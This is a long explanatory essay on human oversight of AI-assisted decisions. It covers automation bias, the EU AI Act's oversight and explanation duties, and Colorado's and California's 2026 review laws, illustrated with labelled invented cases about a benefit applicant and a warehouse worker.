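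The stronger objection is that a judge can question a clerk. A clerk who has read the file can say where a fact came from and which argument was hard to answer, and may warn the judge that the reasoning does not work. Writing the reasons can also show the writer that they do not support the planned conclusion. A tool that produces fluent reasons for either side removes that check. The judge then has a finished argument for one outcome before working through the case, and experiments on written justification suggest that people who have already taken a position mostly defend it.

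Guidance for judges deals mainly with accuracy and responsibility. In July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's first order, the US federal judiciary issued interim guidance that lets judges and their staff try AI tools. It advises caution about delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, tells users to verify all output, and asks courts to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), by five American judges and the legal scholar Maura Grossman, lists drafting routine administrative orders and proofreading draft opinions among the acceptable uses, and insists that the judge remain responsible.

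The guidance for judges in England and Wales, as revised in October 2025, is more cautious about using AI for the reasoning itself. It holds judges personally responsible for material produced in their name, and advises against using AI for legal analysis or for research they cannot verify independently. It accepts AI for administrative work and for summaries that someone checks. The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, concluded in 2023 that technology may assist judges but only judges should decide.

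None of this would have surprised Wingate, whose letter acknowledges that verifying the cases in his orders is his job. Advice to verify is another general warning, and a busy chambers can agree with it and still post the wrong file. A court could instead require the judge to write a short note before anyone asks an AI tool for a draft, giving the outcome, the main ground for it and the answer to the losing side's best argument. A judge could ignore that rule or fill in the note carelessly. But a judge who followed it would have thought the case through before seeing a draft, and the clerk could check the draft against the note.

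### Sampling decisions instead

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the volume of decisions in American benefits programs. During the pandemic, unemployment offices received up to 33 times their usual number of claims. One state estimated it needed at least three times its staff, but staffing grew by only 42%. An office in that position cannot write careful individual reasons for everyone, and few of the people it wrongly refuses will sue.

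They argue that agencies should measure the quality of their systems' decisions, and that adopting AI without doing so probably violates due process. The *Mathews v. Eldridge* test, which Citron also discussed, depends partly on the risk of a wrong decision. An agency that has never measured its errors does not know that risk, or whether people or software make more errors.

Michigan's automated fraud system shows how little work such a check can take. It accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and Ho and colleagues give its error rate as 93%. If someone had investigated 20 accusations picked at random, about 19 would have been wrong. A person who was falsely accused could not have known that almost all the other accusations were false too, however well their own was explained.

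Suppose a visa office refuses 100,000 applications a year, and experienced officers decide 400 of them again without seeing the original decisions. If they find 40 wrong refusals, the error rate is about 10%, and the true figure probably lies between 7% and 13%. The office learns far more from this review than it could from the few applicants who go to court. But a 10% error rate implies roughly 10,000 wrong refusals, and the review has found only 40 of them, or one in 250. Applicants outside the sample do not learn which document failed to persuade the officer, and knowing that about 90% of refusals are correct does not help someone who was wrongly refused.

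A sample can also miss rare errors. If one note in a thousand relies on an invented document, a sample of 400 notes has about a two in three chance of including no such notes.

Sampling also requires a correct answer to compare each decision with. Food assistance usually has one, because the rules set income limits and deductions. Even there, a single figure can combine different problems. Ho and colleagues report that agencies handled nearly half of food assistance denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice, but readers cannot tell from that figure how many of those people should have received benefits. Visa decisions are harder to check because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have left Canada on time. Asking a second officer only measures agreement, and the two officers may agree because they share an unfair assumption about accountants.

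A correct outcome also does not mean that the reasons were sound. Another judge might block the Mississippi law again on proper grounds, and a review that checked only outcomes would then count Wingate's order as correct. Reviewers should therefore also sample the reasons, comparing each factual statement with the file and noting whether the official addressed the strongest opposing evidence.

Stock sentences would make it easier to find refusals that need review. If a sample showed that 40% of refusals using one of Chinook's sentences were wrong, the department could search its records for that sentence and reopen every case that contains it, including those of applicants who never complained.

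## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies on people to catch mistakes while an AI system is in use. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. But the Act does not require the person overseeing a system to record why they followed its advice in an individual case.

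### What providers and deployers have to do

The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. If a software company sells a city a tool that recommends who should get housing benefit, the company is the provider, the city is the deployer, and the caseworker who reads the recommendation is neither.

Some systems count as high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law covers. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, asylum or criminal justice.

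Some tools used for these purposes fall outside the rules. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the scoring system of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, meets the Act's definition of AI, and a checklist like Kentucky's probably would not meet it either. A provider can also conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it only supplements an assessment that a person has already completed. No authority has to check that conclusion before the system is launched, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can give even a supporting tool a lot of influence.

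The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to write instructions that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. These instructions include more than Wisconsin's cautions to judges, which omit how often COMPAS is wrong. But the instructions go to the deployer, and Article 13 does not require anyone to show the accuracy figure to the caseworker.

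The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, it must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
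- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all, in any particular situation
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

The second item is the Act's warning about automation bias. A provider could try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, but the experiments described earlier suggest that this would change few decisions.

The power to override is more substantial, and it would have helped the Florida caseworkers whose software had no option for a relative's application. But Article 14 does not regulate how much work an override may require. A city could make its caseworkers give written reasons whenever they override the system but not when they agree with it, as the Home Office reportedly does, and they would still have the power to override.

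Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition searches like the one that led police to Robert Williams. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each checker confirms 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, but also only 81% of true ones. If the same shadow or baseball cap misleads them both, the share of false matches they both confirm could stay close to 20%.

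EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the double check by treating it as disproportionate. When police search for someone after the event, the European Commission's *Article 26* still bars them from taking a decision that harms a person legally "based solely on" the system's output. This independent-grounds rule is weak, because a match followed by a photo line-up would arguably satisfy it. Detroit's policy now forbids arrests based on that combination.

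Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system works. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. If they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, they must tell those people. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

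The logs are the nearest thing to Citron's audit trail. They could record what the system recommended and perhaps when a caseworker accepted it, but not what the caseworker thought of the evidence. If an applicant's appeal takes eight months, the office might also have deleted the logs by then.

### A refused benefit under Article 86

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision a separate right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure), the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

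In an invented case set in 2028, when the Act's main duties will apply to new systems, Marta applies to her city for housing benefit. The income limit is €1,300 a month. She earns €1,100, and her brother pays her €300 a month to repay a loan. The city's new AI tool counts the repayments as income, calculates her total as €1,400 and recommends refusal. The caseworker accepts the recommendation without opening the loan agreement in her file.

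Marta asks for an explanation. The city replies that an AI system assessed her income and recommended refusal, that a caseworker made the final decision, and that her income of €1,400 was above the limit. The reply is true and covers the AI's role and the main element of the decision. It also helps Marta, because she knows what she earns and can see that the total is €300 too high.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that people must be told enough to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, the city should also tell Marta which payments it counted, so that she can point to the loan agreement. Even with this explanation, Marta would not know whether the caseworker had read the agreement or why they accepted the tool's total.

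Expecting to explain the refusal could have made the caseworker more careful, but Article 86 does little to create that expectation before caseworkers decide, which is when accountability seemed to help most. The city owes an explanation only to people who ask, and anyone on its staff could write it. If one in 50 refused applicants asks, a caseworker can expect few requests, and a colleague may answer them weeks later from the log.

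The right also covers only decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, so an office can avoid it, as with Citron's rule, by claiming that it did not rely on the output. Even without this right, national law often requires offices to give written reasons for refusing a benefit, but they need not mention the AI in those reasons.

Article 86 also gives way when other EU law already provides the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already contains a similar right. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether a lender's decision was decisively based on a credit agency's score, even though a person at the lender could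 have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met all their oversight duties under the AI Act.

If Marta's city refuses nearly everyone the tool recommends refusing, she could argue that the tool made the decision. To rebut this, the city would want evidence of what its caseworkers considered in individual cases, but the AI Act does not require them to record it.

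### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start applying on August 2, 2026. In July, EU legislators postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The present dates are:

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New Annex III systems, such as benefit and hiring tools | December 2, 2027 |
| New high-risk products and safety parts | August 2, 2028 |
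| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant design change |

The exemption for older systems applies to a system's model and so covers copies sold later. If a provider lawfully sells a hiring tool before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the oversight duties would still not apply to a copy an employer bought in 2031.

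The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Formally, the right still applies from August 2, 2026, the date given in the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). However, the rule on older systems applies the whole Act to their operators only under the conditions in the table. On that wording, someone refused a benefit today with the help of an Annex III system could have trouble using Article 86, because every such system now in use predates December 2027. A court might read the rule more narrowly.

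The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that already applies. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they must only "take measures to support" its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. Until Article 26 applies, this duty is the Act's only training requirement for a caseworker who uses a benefit tool.

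The duties were delayed partly because technical standards were late. European standards bodies are drafting harmonised standards, and a provider that follows a published one is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. In July 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier wrote that standards suggesting how to make people aware of automation bias had not yet appeared. A year later, the Omnibus still gave delayed standards and guidance as reasons to postpone the duties.

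The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply the requirements, and the Omnibus extended their scope to deployers' duties under Article 26. The Omnibus set a deadline of August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product law, but no deadline for the guidelines on the requirements. At the national level, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline*, which is based on the 2024 text of the Act.

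### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 of the Act places the duty concerning awareness of automation bias on the provider, which controls only some of the bias's causes. Psychologists have linked the bias to screen design, tiredness, workload, training, the difficulty of the task and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias when it lists the deployer's duties.

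Even if Marta's caseworker had 60 files to finish that day, the software company could truthfully say that it had warned the city about automation bias, and the city that it had assigned a trained person with authority to override the software.

To close this gap, Laux and Ruschemeier read the two articles together. They argue that if overseers need "necessary" training and support, and the Act treats automation bias as a danger to oversight, deployers should also have to address the causes of that bias that they control. This reading is sensible, but a city facing a fine would reply that legislators named automation bias in one article and left it out of the other.

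They also argue that a provider must do more than send a notice. They think measures against automation bias should work, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. On this view, evidence that overseers were biased could help show that the provider or deployer had broken the law.

Evidence of automation bias would be hard to get. One wrong decision rarely proves it, and rerunning an office's decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the information that overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. If a caseworker accepted 60 recommendations after spending 40 seconds on each 30-page file, an expert could safely say that the caseworker had not read the files. The expert would still have to work out whether the cause was trust in the tool or pressure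 to meet the city's daily target.

To judge whether someone trusted an AI tool too much, an inspector also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example in which the provider of a hiring tool treats its results as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio is 75%, so the result fails this test, though with groups this small, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100%. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics, so the right decision may be unclear.

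The duty could also make providers too cautious. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias has a reason to make its tool express doubt often, so that people reject more of its advice. If they then rejected good advice, the deployer and the applicants would be harmed. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including why they distrust it.

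### Professionals who oversaw a discriminatory tool

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment to test whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. It published its full report in January 2025. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the design and the main results.

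First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

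Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Each AI graded every applicant and showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and averaged €6.00 for hiring and €4.40 for lending.

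The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Before seeing any applicants, 60% of the professionals had said they preferred Germans, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their own nationality. Some overrode the fair AI in line with such preferences.

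The researchers told everyone who used the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but these participants still followed it as often as others followed an AI described as fair. This is discouraging for a law that depends on overseers being aware of a problem, although it does not measure the warning's effect, because nobody used the generic AI without the warning.

However, the professionals deferred to the AI much less than Skitka's students did. They followed its advice in 55% of cases, and tossing a coin to choose between two applicants would match the advice about half the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Centre that ran the project, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The professionals often used their own judgment, but this did not remove the discrimination, because their judgment was biased too. Article 14 names only the tendency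 to rely too much on the system, so making overseers aware of that tendency would not address their own biases.

The payments may also have encouraged discrimination. The generic AI predicted performance correctly about 91% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, although the researchers had no separate data to test either on. Someone who wanted the best-performing applicant therefore had a reason to follow the discriminatory advice. An employer can put staff in the same position. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

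Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Article 14 lets them override it in any situation but does not specify when they should. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases. A recruiter who learned that they had picked Germans in 70% of close cases would have a specific possible bias to watch for, unlike one who received only a general reminder about automation bias.

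### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some required that officials keep the discretion to override, and some called for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people being able to oversee an algorithm effectively. Green argued that the evidence suggests they cannot, because people struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often make decisions worse when they override it.

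Second, he argues that when a government adopts such a policy anyway, the presence of an overseer makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. When the tool harms someone, the vendor can say the tool only made a recommendation, and the agency can blame the official who approved it. A rule meant to protect people may then help agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to reject or repair. Tech Policy Press describes a similar danger as "procedural theater", in which a person is present but cannot exercise real scrutiny.

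Green proposed institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. It could then go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved the justification. Marta's city would have to test its caseworkers with the housing tool before using it on applicants. If they caught only five of 50 planted errors, the city could not present their review as a safeguard.

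The AI Act requires providers to meet accuracy standards before they sell a system, and Article 14 treats human oversight partly as a way to deal with risks that remain after providers meet the Act's other requirements. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. But registration is not public approval, and Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to show through testing that real overseers catch a system's errors.

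A defender of the Act could reply that Green asks more of AI tools than of the officials who would otherwise decide alone. Nobody had to prove that unaided judges or caseworkers were accurate before giving them their jobs, and many are inaccurate. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, oversight of the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, so an agency might have failed Green's test and given up a tool that reduced gender bias.

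People can also notice facts about an applicant that no public review of the tool could foresee, such as Marta's loan agreement. Green does not want to remove people from these decisions, so this is an objection to his test only if it would exclude tools that people could oversee well. The people who review an agency's case may also be no better than caseworkers at questioning a confident vendor.

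The reply is persuasive where the alternative to the tool is known to be bad and the tool's mistakes are easy to see in the file. It is much weaker for a tool such as a secret risk score, where an overseer has little to check. There is still disagreement about what an agency should do when nobody has tested its overseers. Green would have the agency wait for the evidence, while the Act would let it go ahead with trained staff who have the power to override the tool.

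A city could run a simple test by adding known errors to a batch of old files and counting how many its caseworkers caught and how often they rejected correct recommendations. It should repeat the test after some months of use, because people who had come to rely on direct answers from an AI became worse at detecting even obvious mistakes, according to research cited by Tech Policy Press. Public authorities that already use high-risk systems have until August 2030 to comply with the Act, so they have plenty of time to run these tests.

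## Human review as defined by Colorado and California in 2026

The EU AI Act requires trained overseers who can override an AI tool, but it doesn't specify what they must do in an individual case. Two American states passed more specific laws in 2026. Colorado's law defines a "meaningful human review", which people can request after a decision goes against them. California's law requires a human check before an employer disciplines or dismisses someone mainly because of a tool's output.

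An invented case shows how the two laws differ. Luis packs 80 boxes an hour in a warehouse where the target is 75. His handheld scanner is faulty and misses 15% of the boxes, so his records show only 68 an hour. A program turns each packer's scanner records into a productivity score, and after a month of low scores it recommends dismissing Luis.

### Colorado's definition

Colorado's law replaced an AI law from 2024. The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that both chambers passed it within nine days in May, with only seven votes against. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, so it does not apply to bail scores or police searches. It also exempts spreadsheets that do not use machine learning and tools that only summarize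 or draft, so a program like Chinook would probably be exempt.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a review is meaningful only if the company designates a reviewer who:

- has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- has training in how to conduct the review
- considers "relevant, available primary evidence"
- "does not default to the system output"
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

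These conditions address several of the failures described earlier. The Florida caseworkers could not override their software, and Wisconsin judges could not find out how much each factor counted in a COMPAS score. Colorado only partly addresses the second problem. A reviewer must be able to learn the principal factors, but a company need not disclose model weights or other trade secrets. Luis's reviewer would learn that his score depends mainly on scans per hour. The program's developer must also tell the company about known limitations, which might include missed scans.

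The duty to consider primary evidence is probably the most useful, because it requires the reviewer to look at something other than the score. The law does not define "primary evidence." The scanner records are more direct evidence of Luis's work than the score is, but a count of the boxes that left his station would be better, since it does not depend on his scanner.

The ban on defaulting to the output is the hardest to enforce. A reviewer who agrees with the tool may have examined the case properly, and only a pattern across many reviews would suggest otherwise. Few companies will have audited the tool's error rate, but suppose one has and knows that 10% of the recommendations are wrong. If its reviewer has upheld 50 in a row, the reviewer has almost certainly missed some errors, because a random batch of 50 would contain none only about once in 200 times.

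### When a company owes a review

A company must provide the review only after an adverse outcome, if the person asks for it, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". Luis would have lost his job before any review. The manager who dismissed him could have accepted the recommendation without opening his file, because the definition applies to the later review, not the original decision.

The attorney general's rules, adopted on November 19, 2026, limit the exception for cost. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of a review, and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence.

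Luis should get a review under these factors, because losing a job does serious harm and someone could compare his records with the shipping count in an hour. If a warehouse dismisses 100 people a year and 30 ask for a two-hour review, the reviews take 60 hours. An employer that rejects 20,000 job applicants has a better argument against offering reviews. If 5% of them ask and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's year.

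### Notices and records in Colorado

The company must tell people about the tool before using it, but a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must also send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. This notice must explain how to get more information, such as the tool's name and the sources of the data, and how to request a correction or a review.

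Luis could ask the company to correct the number of boxes in his records, since that is a factual error. The law does not require companies to correct scores or predictions, so he would need the review to get the decision changed.

The National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an October draft of the rules that also required the notice to give the principal reasons for the outcome, any score the company used and the data behind it. Those details would help Luis a great deal, because he could immediately challenge a figure like "68 boxes an hour", while "A productivity tool contributed to this decision" gives him nothing to dispute.

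Companies must keep compliance records for at least three years, while the EU Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. The examples in the Colorado statute are software versions, lists of changes and documents about fixes. These show which program scored Luis, but not what the reviewer read. A company that wants to prove its review was meaningful will also need the reviewer's notes.

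### The presumption that a score mattered

All these duties to Luis apply only if the program "materially influenced" his dismissal, meaning its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. His manager could say that she based her decision on his whole file. She could give the same answer under Citron's rule and the EU right to an explanation.

Colorado's rules presume that certain AI outputs materially influence a decision unless the company shows otherwise. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article on hiring, quotes the adopted Rule 6.2. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it scores, ranks, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person and the company reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". According to Staney, a company needs evidence about the decision-maker to rebut this,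 such as what else they considered, how much time they had and whether they had the power to reject the tool's answer.

(In August, the law firm Seyfarth described a draft in which the presumption applied only if the output was also consistent with the outcome. Luis's dismissal matches the recommendation, so he would meet that condition too.)

Suppose Luis's manager can show that she spent 40 minutes on his personnel file and had overruled the program in six of her last 20 cases. That is good evidence that she was able to disagree with it, but it does not show that she would have dismissed Luis without seeing his score. The same gap exists in *Loomis*. The October draft was similarly strict in one example, which applied the presumption to a promotion tool even though the manager had interviewed every candidate and read their files.

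A dated note of the manager's decision, written before she saw the score, would be much stronger evidence. The presumption might not even apply, because she would not have reviewed the output before or while deciding. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to have managers decide before they see the score.

Companies cannot avoid the rule just by hiding the scores. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output may also count if a company uses it to filter or narrow the information the decision-maker considers. If the program sends a manager only the files of the ten slowest packers, it has influenced her decision even if she never sees their scores.

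A company that fails to rebut the presumption only has to send the notices and offer the review; it has not broken the law. Those steps may well be cheaper than documenting each manager's independence. This seems to be the rule's main strength. A Colorado company can treat every score a manager saw as an influence, and so avoid the question Judge Horne faced of whether a score had changed the outcome.

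It is unclear when enforcement will begin. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the law. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### What California requires before a dismissal

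California's law is narrower but applies earlier. The legislature passed a similar bill, SB 7, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Among other things, he objected to its "unfocused" notification rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). The new version became law on September 30, 2026, and applies from July 1, 2027.

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output for that decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

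The reviewer's conclusion therefore binds the employer, although the employer could still dismiss the worker on other evidence. The law sets no standard for the reviewer's training, time or knowledge of the tool.

Corroboration can come from "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS means automated decision system) or from other relevant information. The law's examples are supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews.

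California's law does not define "primarily". A manager who says that the score was one consideration among several might escape the duty to corroborate, while Colorado's law would clearly cover her. But in a California enforcement case, once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

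An employer that relied primarily on the system must say so in a separate written notice when it tells the employee of the decision. In the notice, the employer must also state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and give a contact for questions. The employer doesn't have to describe what the human looked at, so it can use the same sentence in every notice. The employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their data that the system used.

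### One dismissal under both laws

Suppose Luis works in Denver, and then suppose the same thing happens in Fresno, California. His manager intends to follow the program's recommendation.

| | Denver | Fresno |
|---|---|---|
| When someone must check | After the dismissal, if Luis asks and a review is commercially reasonable | Before the dismissal, if the employer primarily relies on the score |
| Who checks | A trained person with authority to change the decision | Any person the employer directs to do it |
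| What they examine | Relevant, available primary evidence, with information about the tool | The data behind the score, or other supporting information |
| What Luis receives | A notice within 30 days describing the tool's role and his rights | A notice with the decision, saying that a human corroborated the score |
| What the employer keeps | Proof of compliance, for at least three years | No listed records, but it may have to prove compliance later |

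In Denver, the manager can dismiss Luis based on the score and let the company send the notice. If he asks for a review, the reviewer should examine the scanner records and any other evidence of how many boxes he packed, and must be able to reinstate him. In Fresno, the manager has to arrange a check before dismissing him, but that check could consist of opening the scanner records and confirming that they show 68.

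Neither statute requires a manager to write down why she accepted a score. A careful manager might still write, "The scanner recorded 68 boxes an hour, but the shipping count for his station shows 80. I have sent the scanner for repair and will not dismiss him." Someone else could check that note in a few minutes, and it would be good evidence that the company had not defaulted to the program's answer.

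### Whether the scanner records can corroborate the score

The California law appears to let an employer confirm a score using the same data that produced it. Whether such a check protects Luis depends on where the error arose.

If the program had added up his boxes wrongly or used another packer's records, anyone who checked the scanner data could have found the mistake. But his scanner failed before the program did anything, so he appears slow in both the records and the score calculated from them. This resembles the photo line-up in Detroit, where the contractor compared photos with the same misleading video that the software had searched.

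Suppose the program flags 100 packers and is right about 80 of them. Of the other 20, five were flagged because of calculation errors and 15 because of faulty scanners. A manager who checks every flag against the scanner records can clear at most those five. Of the 95 still flagged, 15 are not slow, so the error rate falls only from 20% to about 16%. Those 15 would then receive a notice saying that a human had corroborated the output.

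Other evidence on the law's list can have the same weakness. If Luis's supervisor writes evaluations from the weekly scores, a poor evaluation adds no new evidence. The shipping count or an hour spent watching him work would not depend on the scanner. Asking Luis might be quickest, since he may know that the scanner keeps failing, but neither statute specifically requires the reviewer to hear from him.

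The bill's sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, initially described a stricter test. His office promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). When the legislature approved the bill, his office promised only "verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

A lawyer for Luis could still argue that looking at the records is not enough. The law requires the reviewer to corroborate "the decision", and records that match a score are better evidence that the program calculated correctly than that someone should be fired. The lawyer could add that the law's definition of an output includes "data" generated by the system, so an employer who has only the system's records has relied solely on the system. The employer would reply that the law explicitly allows the data behind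 an output as corroboration. The employer's reading seems to fit the text better, though it weakens the safeguard.

There is a reasonable case for allowing such data. If a program flags someone for missing ten shifts, the time-clock records may be the best evidence, and requiring a witness as well would add little. Records are weaker evidence when they only indirectly measure what the employer cares about or come from equipment that often fails. A better rule would let the reviewer use the original data only after checking that it was accurate for this employee.

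### Objections from employers

Employers' groups object most strongly to Colorado's timetable and the breadth of its presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least 12 months after the final rules are published, or a grace period. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind the office later.

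The complaint about time is fair. The state adopted its rules only six weeks before the law takes effect, and Staney says most hiring teams have never written down what their human review involves. Training reviewers and finding out which tools managers use could easily take longer than six weeks.

Crenshaw also wanted the presumption narrowed to match the statute, which requires that the score affect the outcome. A manager may glance at a score and ignore it. But the statute explicitly lets the attorney general adopt presumptions about influence, and a company can rebut this one. If companies were exempt whenever a manager claimed to have ignored the score, the law would depend on claims nobody can check.

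CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, objected to the threshold in Colorado's statute. It noted that California's privacy rules apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and warned that Colorado's broader language could discourage innovation and disrupt ordinary business. A company that operates in both states would have to classify its tools under two standards. But a manager who approves every recommendation has not formally been replaced, and automation bias is a problem because managers like her still take part in decisions.

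### Objections from the workers' side

EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger Colorado rules. For workers, the most obvious weakness is that review comes after the harm and only on request. Someone who has just lost a job may not read the notice, or may doubt that the company would reverse its decision.

Enforcement could also be limited. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general acts, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. That would leave little time to check whether reviewers across the state defaulted to a score.

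California's bill lost several worker protections as it moved through the legislature. Earlier versions published by CalMatters would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data. They also covered "deactivation", the usual term for cutting off a worker's access to an app. The final law mainly protects employees, offers them a description of their data, and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which might matter little to a large employer, though a court can also award punitive damages.

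The California law does not apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides protection from algorithmic management. A union could use such an agreement to set stricter rules, such as requiring evidence from outside the monitoring system before any dismissal.

Another objection is that neither state requires the reviewer to be someone new. Colorado lets the company designate the reviewer, and the statute does not exclude the manager who made the original decision, who would have her own position to defend. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a reviewer who is both informed and independent. Colorado's definition does a good deal to make the reviewer informed, much more than California's does. To get an independent review, Luis would need someone who had not already decided to dismiss him and who would not suffer for saying that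 the manager was wrong.
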